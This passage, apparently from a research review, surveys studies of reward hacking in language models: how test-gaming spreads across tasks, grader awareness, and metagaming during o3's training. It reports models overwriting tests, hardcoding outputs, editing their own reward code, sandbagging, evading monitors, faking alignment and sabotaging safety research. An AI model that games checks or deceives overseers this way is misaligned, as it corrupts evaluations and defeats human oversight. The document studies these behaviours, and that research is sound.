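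In 2026, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why models learn this broad behaviour when the training data require only the narrow one. A model could learn to give bad advice on one subject alone, but only when they added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The general solution was more efficient than the narrow one, because it reached a lower training loss for a change of the same size. It was also more stable, because disturbing it harmed performance on the training data less.

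The efficiency measure resembles the one for grokking, but the advantage probably has a different cause. A fine-tuned model doesn't have to build a general circuit if it already learned a concept of harmful behaviour in pretraining. Increasing the influence of that concept may take a smaller change than confining the behaviour to medical questions.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* gives another sign that the narrow solution is hard to reach. It tested 29 ways of varying the learning rate on one model and one subject, and none produced a model that learned the training data at least as well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

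If exploits work the same way, training on one of them could directly strengthen a general disposition, and the coding model would not first need three established habits to merge. This would be a third route to reward-seeking, besides finding the complete thought by chance and joining habits that had developed separately.

Researchers disagree about how general the result is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment spreads mainly to questions that resemble the training data. They fine-tuned six models, in 12 combinations of model and data, and tested them on 822 prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the centre of the training data in the model's internal activity. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between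 distance and harmfulness. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance probably predicts harmfulness less well for a single prompt.

Format mattered as well as content, since turning advice into code, or code into advice, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues also looked for a single internal direction behind all the misalignment. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

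These results are compatible with the comparison by Soligo and colleagues, since a broad solution can be more efficient than a narrow one and still have its strongest effect on inputs similar to its training data. But they count against the idea that any narrow training activates the same general disposition. Writing code to fit the tests and padding an explanation in prose could each strengthen a separate disposition, since they differ in format much as insecure code and medical advice do.

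### Combining skills learned separately

Reward-seeking also requires a model to combine abilities, because it has to act on what it infers about the grader. Several groups have tested whether reinforcement learning can teach such combinations, mostly in mathematics and puzzles.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a language model simple functions one at a time, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to combine functions in pairings it had not practised, and to combine more functions than the training problems did.

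*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with this one. Its problems are chains of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations substantially improved the model's performance if it had first seen worked examples of two-calculation chains. The same training did not help if the model had seen only the separate calculations, even though it could do every one of them.

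This disagreement closely parallels the dispute over reward-seeking. In *Select and Improve*, some version of the combination had to exist before reward could strengthen it. This may be because a model that has never practiced chaining gets every long chain wrong, so there are no correct attempts to reinforce. Shorter chains might then provide the missing intermediate stage.

Once training does reward combinations, the ability extends beyond them. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. It then tested models on chains of three:

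| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy without joined problems in training | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied this question in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models reused familiar sub-calculations in arrangements they had not seen in training. They mastered solutions that split the work evenly before those that required a long series of dependent steps. Some of these long, lopsided solutions remained fragile.

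Training models on separate skills is a much less dependable way to teach them to combine those skills. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, but on no problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but in almost every case they failed to combine the two. By contrast, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

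For the coding model, the structure of the tasks would therefore matter more than the strength of each habit. If it finds scoring scripts in one environment and follows rubrics in another, it may become excellent at both and never connect them. Training would reward combining the two skills if a task required the model to open a script, work out which tests count and write code that passes them. After practicing on such tasks, the model might also combine the skills in longer or less familiar ones.

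Such a connection leaves the original skills in place. A model that reads a script and then writes code to suit it still needs one circuit for reading and another for writing. So reward-seeking could be assembled gradually by linking existing circuits in sequence, even if the kind of replacement seen in grokking never happens.

### Existing concepts in models that learned to hack

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) examined what reinforcement learning changes inside a model that learns to hack its tests. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. Code earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no instruction suggested it.

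From the first training step, both models tried to rewrite the tests, so training did not have to assemble the basic exploit. Most attempts failed at first because the new tests contained checks that the models' own code couldn't pass. The models then went back to solving the problems, but few of their solutions were correct. After about 25 steps, they returned to the exploit and replaced the tests with print statements that always succeed. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B hacked 78.9%.

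To follow the concepts involved, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of similar sentences that differed in whether they expressed taking a shortcut, deceiving someone or being aware of an evaluation. None of the sentences was about coding. For each concept they calculated the average difference in internal activity,

d = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ is the model's activity at the end of the sentence that expresses the concept, hᵢ⁻ is its activity at the end of the matching sentence, and N is the number of pairs, which was 60. The result is a direction in the space of internal activity, and the researchers scored each attempt at a problem by how far its activity extended in that direction.

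Training barely changed the directions for the three concepts, but it did change how active they were. The cosine similarity between each direction in the original model and in the trained one was at least 0.99, whether or not the model had learned to hack. The shortcut score rose along with the rate of hacking, and a randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen honest attempt 97% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for unrelated concepts such as formality. Activity along the deception direction increased only modestly. Activity along the evaluation-awareness direction rose moderately in Phi-4-mini but stayed almost flat in Llama-3.2-3B.

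This suggests that training reused existing concepts more than it built new ones, which is consistent with Turner's concession about a new "motivational circuit". But the test would miss any concept the researchers hadn't thought to look for, and training can form new connections into and out of a direction without changing the direction itself.

The runs also lasted only 200 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00007. Even weight decay as strong as in the grokking experiment would have shrunk each parameter by at most about 1.4%, so an efficient circuit had little chance to displace an inefficient one.

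Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking and not as strategy aimed at an evaluator. Their example sentences make this less certain. One shortcut sentence describes an evaluator that checks for certain keywords and a plan to score well by including them. The sentence paired with it describes the same evaluator and a plan to write a safe response. The difference between the two is close to reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it, whereas the evaluation sentences are mostly about being watched or tested. The "shortcut" direction may therefore contain some of the reasoning about graders that the evaluation direction missed.

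Hacking also did not depend entirely on that direction. When the researchers blocked it while the models generated their training answers, the resulting models still hacked 72.3% and 53.4% of test problems. Reducing the reward for attempts with high shortcut scores worked better, cutting the rates to 24.9% and 15.1%.

### Grader awareness in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, provides evidence at a much larger scale. Anthropic looked for grader awareness, or reasoning about being graded, in the model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning, because it didn't always appear in the written reasoning.

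Grader awareness became more common as training went on. It was more common in some groups of coding environments than in others, and less common in deployment than in training. To test whether it influenced the model, Anthropic used steering, which changes a model's internal activity along a chosen direction while it runs. Steering against grader awareness changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding environments.

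The shared-component argument predicts a representation of grading that grows during training and affects behaviour. The steering result is the most important evidence here because it shows that the representation affects behaviour, which growth alone would not show. However, a change in how a model communicates is quite different from a change in whether it exploits a test. The differences between environments also fit a context-dependent disposition better than a single drive that is always active.

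We also can't tell from a representation's growth alone whether it was assembled gradually. Pretraining could have supplied the whole representation and reward then made it more active, or several narrower circuits could have started feeding into it.

### The missing observation

No study appears to have tracked the circuits for several exploits through a training run and found that one general circuit replaced them. Behavioural evidence can't show whether this happens. Højmark and colleagues found that training a model to hack raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points, but either a new shared circuit or stronger links between old ones could have caused the increase.

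To test whether the habits had merged, researchers could start with a model that already responds to its beliefs about graders, identify the parts responsible, and disable those parts in earlier checkpoints. If the habits had merged, disabling the shared parts would do increasing damage to test-fitting, script-hunting and padding alike as training progressed. The parts that once served each habit separately would matter less and less, as the memorised sums did in the grokking experiments. If those separate parts still mattered as much as before, the model would have gained a general judgement about graders without losing its special-purpose habits.

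## Does learning one exploit make a model use others?

In 2024, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether a language model that learns mild forms of reward hacking will go on to serious ones. Their paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, used a staged curriculum of five tasks that a model could game, starting with flattery and moving on to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The last task, which the models never trained on, gave them a chance to edit the code that calculated their own reward. According to a 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, success at the easier kinds of gaming made later exploitation more likely, and the trained models sometimes edited their reward code.

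This progression was less dependable in later work. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues repeated the curriculum with gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to be honest and harmless as well as helpful, whereas the original experiment had used models trained only to be helpful. At each stage, they fine-tuned the model on its attempts that scored above a threshold. When the model had one attempt per problem, it did not edit its reward code in any of three runs. Two of the runs stopped after the second task because the model produced too few successful attempts at the third.

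The researchers then changed how they collected the training attempts, letting the model see its score, write down how it could do better, and try again up to five times. In two of three runs, a model trained on these attempts occasionally edited its reward code, even though the test allowed only one attempt. Models that reflected in the same way but weren't trained on the curriculum never did this, so practice at the milder exploits seems to have mattered. In one case, the model wrote that its edit would "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score", which is explicit reward-seeking.

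Other transcripts were less clear. In some, the model tried to finish the remaining checklist items even though its instructions said it was too late. The tasks also offered no honest way to get a high score, so every attempt used for training was an exploit. In ordinary training, exploits would probably make up a small fraction of the successful attempts.

### Three explanations of spread

If the coding model's three habits had partly merged, training on one should make the others more common. But exploits can also spread for reasons unrelated to reward-seeking.

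Practising one exploit might strengthen a model's tendency to work out what the grader checks and act on it, so that it exploits other graders too. The exploits might instead share a surface skill. For example, a habit of copying expected outputs works on any task with visible tests, whether or not the model thinks about scoring. Training might also change the character the model plays. Language models learn from pretraining text what kind of agent cheats, and a model that practises cheating might start to behave like that kind of agent in other ways.

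If the model learned only a surface skill, it should use exploits only on tasks where the same technique works. If it learned a disposition directed at the grader, it should also use exploits that need a different technique, but its behavior should change little where nothing resembles a grader. If its character changed, it should also engage in misconduct that earns no score, and how much the behavior spreads should depend on what the model associates with cheating.

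### Between code and flattery

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on one kind of exploit at a time and then tested it on three: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagreed), length bias (padding a summary), and code gaming (hardcoding outputs or manipulating tests). The baseline was the same model before reinforcement learning. The table gives the rate of each exploit, based on three runs per condition.

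| Exploit tested | Baseline | After sycophancy training | After length-bias training | After code-gaming training | After training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2% | 72.4% | 41.8% | 58.7% | 68.9% |
| Length bias | 8.1% | 35.2% | 52.3% | 31.4% | 78.1% |
| Code gaming | 4.2% | 28.3% | 22.6% | 61.3% | 59.7% |

Training on code gaming raised sycophancy by 22.5 percentage points, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming by 24.1. Manipulating a test and giving in to a user share few techniques, so a common surface skill probably doesn't explain the spread. A disposition aimed at the grader could explain it, as could a change in the model's character.

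A general weakening of the model's earlier training could also explain the result. The baseline had no reinforcement learning, and the comparison doesn't include models trained in the same way on a reward that couldn't be exploited. The exploiting model also lost reward when a second network, the "Auditor", identified its answers as exploits. This may have taught it to be evasive in general, which ordinary training would not.

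A single shared drive would also produce a more regular pattern than the one in the table. Suppose training on exploit i strengthens the drive by aᵢ, and exploit j responds to the drive with sensitivity bⱼ. The rate of exploit j should then rise by

Tᵢⱼ = aᵢ bⱼ

The results do not fit well with a single drive that every exploit trains and every exploit uses, although some of the mismatch could be noise. Length bias rose by 27.1 points after training on sycophancy and 23.3 after training on code gaming, so code training would have strengthened such a drive about 86% as much as sycophancy training did. Code gaming rose by 24.1 points after training on sycophancy and 18.4 after training on length bias, so length training would have strengthened the drive about 76% as much as sycophancy training did. Code training raised sycophancy by 22.5 points, so length training should have raised it by about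 22.5 × 0.76/0.86, or 20 points, but it rose by only 5.6.

Training on one exploit increased the use of the others by 15% to 62% as much as training on them directly did, so the results don't fit the idea that the exploits are completely separate habits either.

Beigi and colleagues also plotted the reward model's internal activity while it processed exploitative answers. Sycophantic and padded answers fell in almost the same region, and code gaming formed its own cluster nearby. Because the plot describes the reward model, it doesn't show whether the exploits share circuits in the model that learned to use them. Exploits also didn't spread according to how close they were in the plot, since training on length bias affected sycophancy least of all.

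An Auditor trained on sycophancy recognised padded answers about as well as one trained on padding, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Auditor trained on sycophancy scored only 0.58 on code gaming. A detector trained on one exploit can therefore recognise another, even when a model that learns the first doesn't readily use the second.

Compared with direct training alone, training on all three exploits together led to a higher rate of length bias but slightly lower rates of sycophancy and code gaming. Beigi and colleagues interpret the combined training as helping the model learn general reward-seeking faster, but the rates for sycophancy and code gaming don't support this.

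### From one coding exploit to another

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how cheating spreads, using a task where they could measure it exactly. The model must combine several given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes the expression in one file and a second file tests it, but the model can edit both. Training rewards the model for passing the test. The researchers separately checked whether the expression solved the original puzzle, and counted a pass without a correct solution as a hack.

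Only two of eight models learned to hack when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% happened to cheat. Several then learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a hacking rate of 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions from Qwen's fine-tuning data, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

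Some models started hacking when their success rate on the real task levelled off, while others gave up correct solutions they had been producing and hacked instead. The first pattern resembles Geodesic's simulation in which a policy learned honest work first and later switched to a hack that earned more. That pattern also means that a test of whether one exploit leads to others could come too early, because a model that is still improving at honest work may not yet use an exploit that it would use later.

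To test whether the cheating carried over, Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, with up to three visible tests each. Another language model judged whether the solutions that passed these tests had copied or hardcoded the answers. The rate of cheating among passing solutions rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. The rates were lower on harder problems from LeetCode (14% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct).

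These rates are shares of passing solutions, so they would also rise if a model lost the ability to solve problems honestly. But that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If a model started with 97 honest passes for every 3 hacks, the honest passes would have to fall to about 5 for the same 3 hacks to make up 38%. Deducting reward for hacking the number puzzles lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to as low as 15% on HumanEval and 3% on LeetCode.

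In the number puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced the checking code in almost every hack, but on HumanEval it cheated by hardcoding answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models generalised a disposition to exploit the reward rather than a particular technique. This is better evidence for a grader-directed disposition than the reuse of one trick would be. Still, both exploits depend on reading a test file and noticing what it requires. The models might have learned that tests are worth exploiting without learning anything about graders in general, and the experiment included no tasks outside programming.

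*Investigating reward hacking*, by the open research group EleutherAI, separates the ability to find exploits from the inclination to use them. The group built coding problems with 26 kinds of faulty checker, fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds, and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

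The two models therefore had similar skill at finding exploits but very different inclinations to use them. Fine-tuning made Qwen better at finding new exploits only when asked, which is consistent with a shared skill. GPT-OSS also became more likely to use them unasked, which requires something more, either a disposition towards the checker or a change of character. Training on the same exploits can evidently affect model families differently. However, these models learned from demonstrations, and EleutherAI had found that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, through reinforcement learning without a prompt to look for exploits.

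### From exploits to other misconduct

Two influential studies from 2025 looked for effects beyond further exploits. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on demonstrations of low-stakes reward hacking. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the models then hacked in new environments and in some cases became misaligned in broader ways. Because the models were trained by imitation, they could have learned a manner of behaving as well as a method of getting reward. Khalifa and colleagues also point out that most of the demonstrations were deliberately written hacks, whereas only about one in 80 of their own fine-tuning examples involved cheating.

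In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models in coding environments that Anthropic had used to develop its products. Models that learned to exploit these environments later sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. None of these behaviors earned reward in the coding tasks. When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned.

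In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. They told the models about three exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents before reinforcement learning. As a control, they trained models in the same environments with the exploits disabled. Most of the models learned to hack, but wider misalignment was inconsistent.

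One run of Olmo 3 7B, trained on the documents, had an average misalignment score of 12.8%. In a simulated trading firm, it framed a colleague in 65% of trials. On general questions from earlier research on detecting emergent misalignment, it gave misaligned answers only 2.5% of the time. Misalignment clearly increased over the control in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, but less clearly in the 7B model, because its control had also become somewhat misaligned. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest model, became less misaligned when the researchers used both the documents and the prompt.

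Framing a colleague shares no technique with skipping a test, so the model can't just be reusing a surface skill. But the scenario does contain something like a score. The trading assistant learns that if one more human manager breaks the rules, its firm will expand the AI programme, which would increase the assistant's returns and influence. A model that had learned to raise visible metrics might frame the colleague for that reason, without having become generally malicious.

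In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) give stronger evidence for a change of character. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by hardcoding the expected outputs. They compared it with models trained on a patched version of the environment. Only models that learned to hack became more misaligned in simulated conversations and workplace scenarios. Telling the model in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable prevented this increase, as in the Anthropic experiment.

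That prompt changed what hacking meant without changing which code earned reward, so its effect is consistent with a change in the model's character. However, the model may have learned to behave this way only when the prompt was present. Khalifa and colleagues found that hacking itself almost disappeared when they removed a similar prompt. If the whole habit depends on a phrase in the prompt, a later test without that phrase provides little evidence about why the habit would otherwise have spread.

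Another of Jose and Stastny's experiments avoids this problem. They first trained the model on about 19,000 synthetic documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, then trained it to hack coding tests. Afterwards, it gave consequence-based reasons for ethical choices much more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone. The coding reward didn't favour any view of ethics, so neither a surface skill nor a grader-directed disposition explains the change. Learning to hack seems to have led the model to adopt a trait it associated with reward hackers.

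The researchers also tried to change the model's association between reward hacking and misconduct by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to describe reward hacking more favourably, even when challenged. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated view of reward hacking is therefore a poor guide to how learning to hack will affect it.

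Learning to reward hack doesn't always change a model's character, though. In another experiment, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 became frequent reward hackers with almost no wider misalignment. When a model's character does change, that can lead it to use other exploits even if the habits behind them remain separate. A model that acts like a cheat might use every exploit it knows, and might also misbehave where no grader could reward it.

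### Why uneven spread suggests partial merging

Uneven spread also appeared in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. Models trained on four kinds of loophole learned to appear safe only in test-like situations, copy text to raise an automatic score, overstate the correctness of their answers, and alter an exposed score field. These strategies transferred in "structured but limited" ways. They also passed from a capable model to others trained on its outputs, and in several cases lasted longer in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning. A model can copy a technique from another without acquiring a motive, so spread between models is weaker evidence of merging than transfer between exploits within one model.

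If one drive controlled every exploit, training on any of them should make the model more likely to use every other exploit it knows how to carry out. If the exploits had nothing in common, training on one should not affect the others. With partial merging, the effect should fall somewhere in between, because exploits can share some parts and not others.

Suppose the coding model needs three skills to fit the visible tests: reading tests, judging what the grader checks, and writing special cases. Overwriting the tests uses the first two skills plus file editing. Padding an explanation uses only the second, plus a list of likely topics. If training on test-fitting strengthens each of its three skills by one unit, test-fitting gains three units, overwriting gains two, and padding gains one. The training spreads strongly to the other coding exploit and weakly to the prose exploit, even though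 all three involve judging what the grader checks.

The *Countdown-Code* results fit this picture, since a model that practised overwriting tests began to hardcode answers in other programming tasks. Wu and Tang's "shortcut" direction, which became more active in models that learned to hack, could be one such shared part. The results from Beigi and colleagues support partial sharing but fit less neatly, because the strongest links were not always between the exploits that looked most alike. Whether learning one exploit leads to another presumably depends on which computations they share inside the model, and an observer may not be able to guess that from the model's answers.

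Partial merging is easy to defend after the fact, because some arrangement of shared parts can explain almost any uneven pattern in how training on one habit affects others. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers first measured the overlap between two habits, then used it to predict how far training on one would spread to the other.

Uneven spread also doesn't show that the habits merged during training, since they may already have overlapped after pretraining. To check, researchers could take early and late checkpoints from one run, briefly train each on test-fitting in the same way, and measure how much padding and script-hunting increase. If the habits were merging, both should increase more in the later checkpoints, after adjusting for how common each habit already was.

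## Does attention to the grader help a model find new exploits?

A model can only practise an exploit after finding it. If a model sometimes considers how its grader works before it acts, it may find exploits more often, and the reward for them may make it consider the grader more often. This feedback loop would fit gradual assembly well, because occasional thoughts about scoring could grow into a general disposition even if the model didn't start with reward as a goal.

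### How the loop would work

1. In a few of its attempts, the model pays attention to the grader. For example, it wonders what the tests check or opens the scoring script.
2. These attempts find exploits more often than the rest.
3. An exploit raises the attempt's score, and the update strengthens everything in that attempt, including the thoughts about the grader that preceded the exploit.
4. The model then pays attention to the grader more often and finds more exploits.

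The coding model's habit of looking for the scoring script could lead it into the loop. It opens a script to copy the sample outputs and finds that the script only checks whether the program ends without an error. It makes the program end early and passes. The update strengthens the early exit, the search for the script, and the reasoning about what the script checks.

Some invented numbers illustrate how the loop could speed up. Suppose the model finds a new exploit once in 10,000 attempts when it ignores the grader and once in 500 when it pays attention. If a is the share of attentive attempts, the overall rate of finds is

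a/500 + (1 − a)/10,000

If the model attends to the grader in 5% of attempts, 100,000 attempts include 5,000 attentive ones, which yield 10 exploits, and 95,000 others, which yield 9.5. The attentive 5% thus produce about half of the exploits. At 50% attention, the attentive attempts yield 100 exploits and the others yield 5, so the total is about 5.4 times higher. A starting point of 5% is plausible, since Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that detected grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

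### What would stop it

The loop needs new exploits to continue. Once a model uses an exploit by rote, it no longer has to think about the grader to use it, so attention to the grader adds no reward on those tasks. If no exploits were left to find, the loop would stop increasing attention, but nothing in it would reduce attention.

Detection and penalties could reverse the loop. Suppose an exploit earns 1 when developers miss it and −1 when they catch it, while a failed attempt earns 0. Once developers catch more than half of exploits, an exploit earns less on average than a failed attempt. But attention to the grader might also help a model avoid detection. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI testing organisation METR, cites OpenAI's finding that training against exploits sometimes leads to cheating that is harder for a monitor to detect.

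Attention to the grader might also lower reward on average. In the illustration, exploits raise the average score of attentive attempts by only 1/500 − 1/10,000, or 0.0019. If developers deduct 0.02 per 100 tokens, as in the earlier example of a length penalty, ten extra tokens of reasoning would outweigh that gain. But the average understates the effect of exploits on tasks that the model otherwise always fails. If one attempt in a group of 16 passes by using an exploit and the rest fail, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87.

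### Do attentive attempts find more exploits?

METR tested an early version of o3 on two collections of software and AI research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of HCAST attempts and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, where the model could see the whole scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to bypass and may have primed the model to think of doing so. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention to the grader.

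EleutherAI found with its Qwen models that direct instructions to look for exploits make a clearer difference. In one run without such a prompt, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. However, telling a model to look for exploits also implies permission to use them.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that 72% of reward-hacking episodes in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tasks for language models that use tools, included an explicit rationale. This doesn't show that the reasoning helped, because honest attempts might contain similar reasoning. If 72% of exploits came from attempts in which the model attended to the grader, and only 5% of all attempts were of that kind, the model would find exploits about 49 times as often in those attempts as in the others. If 60% were of that kind, it would find exploits only about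 1.7 times as often.

### Metagaming during o3's training

The main evidence that attention to graders grows during training comes from Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026). They studied part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. Another model read o3's written reasoning and flagged metagaming.

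Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On these evaluations, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. On hard engineering tasks the share stayed at zero, so the model had not started to treat everything as an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of task.

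The model seems to have changed in what it tended to think about rather than in its ability to work things out. When the researchers directly asked it to tell test transcripts from real ones, its performance did not improve significantly over the same period.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In Log Falsification, a test where the model records values above a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify them, metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same.

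The model also acted on these thoughts by searching its environment for a grader it assumed was there. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described models looking for files with names such as "grader.py".

Early in training, the model rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to monitoring or scoring outside the task. The researchers found these words only by reading many transcripts, so counting the word "reward" would have missed part of the change.

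It is less clear how much this reasoning changed the model's decisions. In one test, the model considered an increasingly wide range of ideas about what might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions did not change significantly overall. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. One study of openly available models found that their behaviour changed little when they wrote that they were being evaluated, while another found that this awareness reduced covert misconduct.

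### Attention without a visible supply of exploits

Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low across all the training environments. This is the strongest evidence against the loop as an explanation of their results, because successful exploits should also have become more common if the loop were driving the growth in metagaming.

The loop could still have operated if monitors missed subtle exploits, or if exploits earlier in o3's training had already started it, but neither possibility has direct support. Failed exploits can't drive the loop, because they earn no reward. In *X-Coder* (2026), 60 of 700 answers by a coding model trained with reinforcement learning contained a hacking pattern, usually memorised sample outputs. Of those 60, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general solution.

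How strongly training reinforces attention to the grader depends on how much better attentive attempts score than others. Even thousands of exploits in a large run may barely change that difference if they are a tiny share of attempts. Suppose 20% of attempts are attentive, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds through an exploit, always after attention to the grader. Exploits then add 0.005 to the average score of attentive attempts. If attention also made honest work succeed one percentage point more often, that would add 0.01, or twice as much. Metagaming in o3 therefore probably grew mostly because it helped in some way other than finding exploits.

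### Other ways attention could pay

Attention to the grader might help with ambiguous tasks. Suppose a task asks for a function that averages a list but doesn't say what to return when the list is empty, and the hidden tests accept only one of two reasonable answers. A model that guesses passes half the time, while one that considers what a test writer would probably check passes, say, 70% of the time. If one task in ten has a gap like this, attention to the grader adds 0.02 to the average score, about ten times what exploits added in the illustration.

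nostalgebraist defends this kind of inference in *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes*. A language model receives only text and has to work out where it came from and what its author wants. On this view, going outside the "narrative" of the task is a poor reason to call some of that reasoning metagaming. Schoen replied that the model often reasons about monitors and rewards that appear nowhere in the task. Both points could be right, since a habit that helps with ambiguous tasks could carry over to unambiguous ones.

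Another o3 result fits this explanation. In the Sandbagging QA test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated. In one version, scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, scoring below the threshold would. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the version that penalised high scores. That version gives the model a reason to do badly on questions that seem to call for correct answers, so it is harder for the model to tell what it is supposed to do.

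Attention can also help a model avoid penalties. In one transcript, the model was told to do a calculation without code but considered running code anyway. It decided to obey because someone monitoring the conversation would see the code run. If developers penalise such violations during training, attention could increase reward by making the model break fewer rules.

### From honest work to exploits

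Attention to the grader that grows because it helps with honest work could still lead to exploits later. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers studied this possibility by giving GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one incorrect test each and telling it to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. They discarded every answer that contained special cases and fine-tuned the model on the honest answers, with the instruction removed from the prompts. The model then wrote special cases more often than before. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts, it wrote them less often.

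Half of the reasoning that accompanied the honest answers mentioned the test cases, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. Turner, who mentored the project, took the result as support for his view that updates strengthen the computations behind an answer as well as the answer itself. But the researchers didn't train a model on the answers without the reasoning, so they can't be sure that the reasoning caused the result. They also used supervised fine-tuning, and the same data reduced hacking in GPT-4.1, which hacked often before training. They doubt that this mechanism explains why leading models hack today.

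The loop could therefore start late. Attention to the grader might first become more common because it helps with ambiguous tasks, and lead to exploits only when the model's honest work stops improving. Some of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained began to cheat at about that point.

By the end of the o3 run, the model would work hard to use a clue about its reward. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the late checkpoint decoded a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, then followed it instead of its instructions. It sometimes did so even when the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning, a warning it dismissed as a bluff.

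### A training run with exploits available

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied a training run where exploits did become common. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with an incomplete set of tests and three known ways to cheat, such as returning an object that counts as equal to anything. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what loophole it used, if any. Other models scored its replies.

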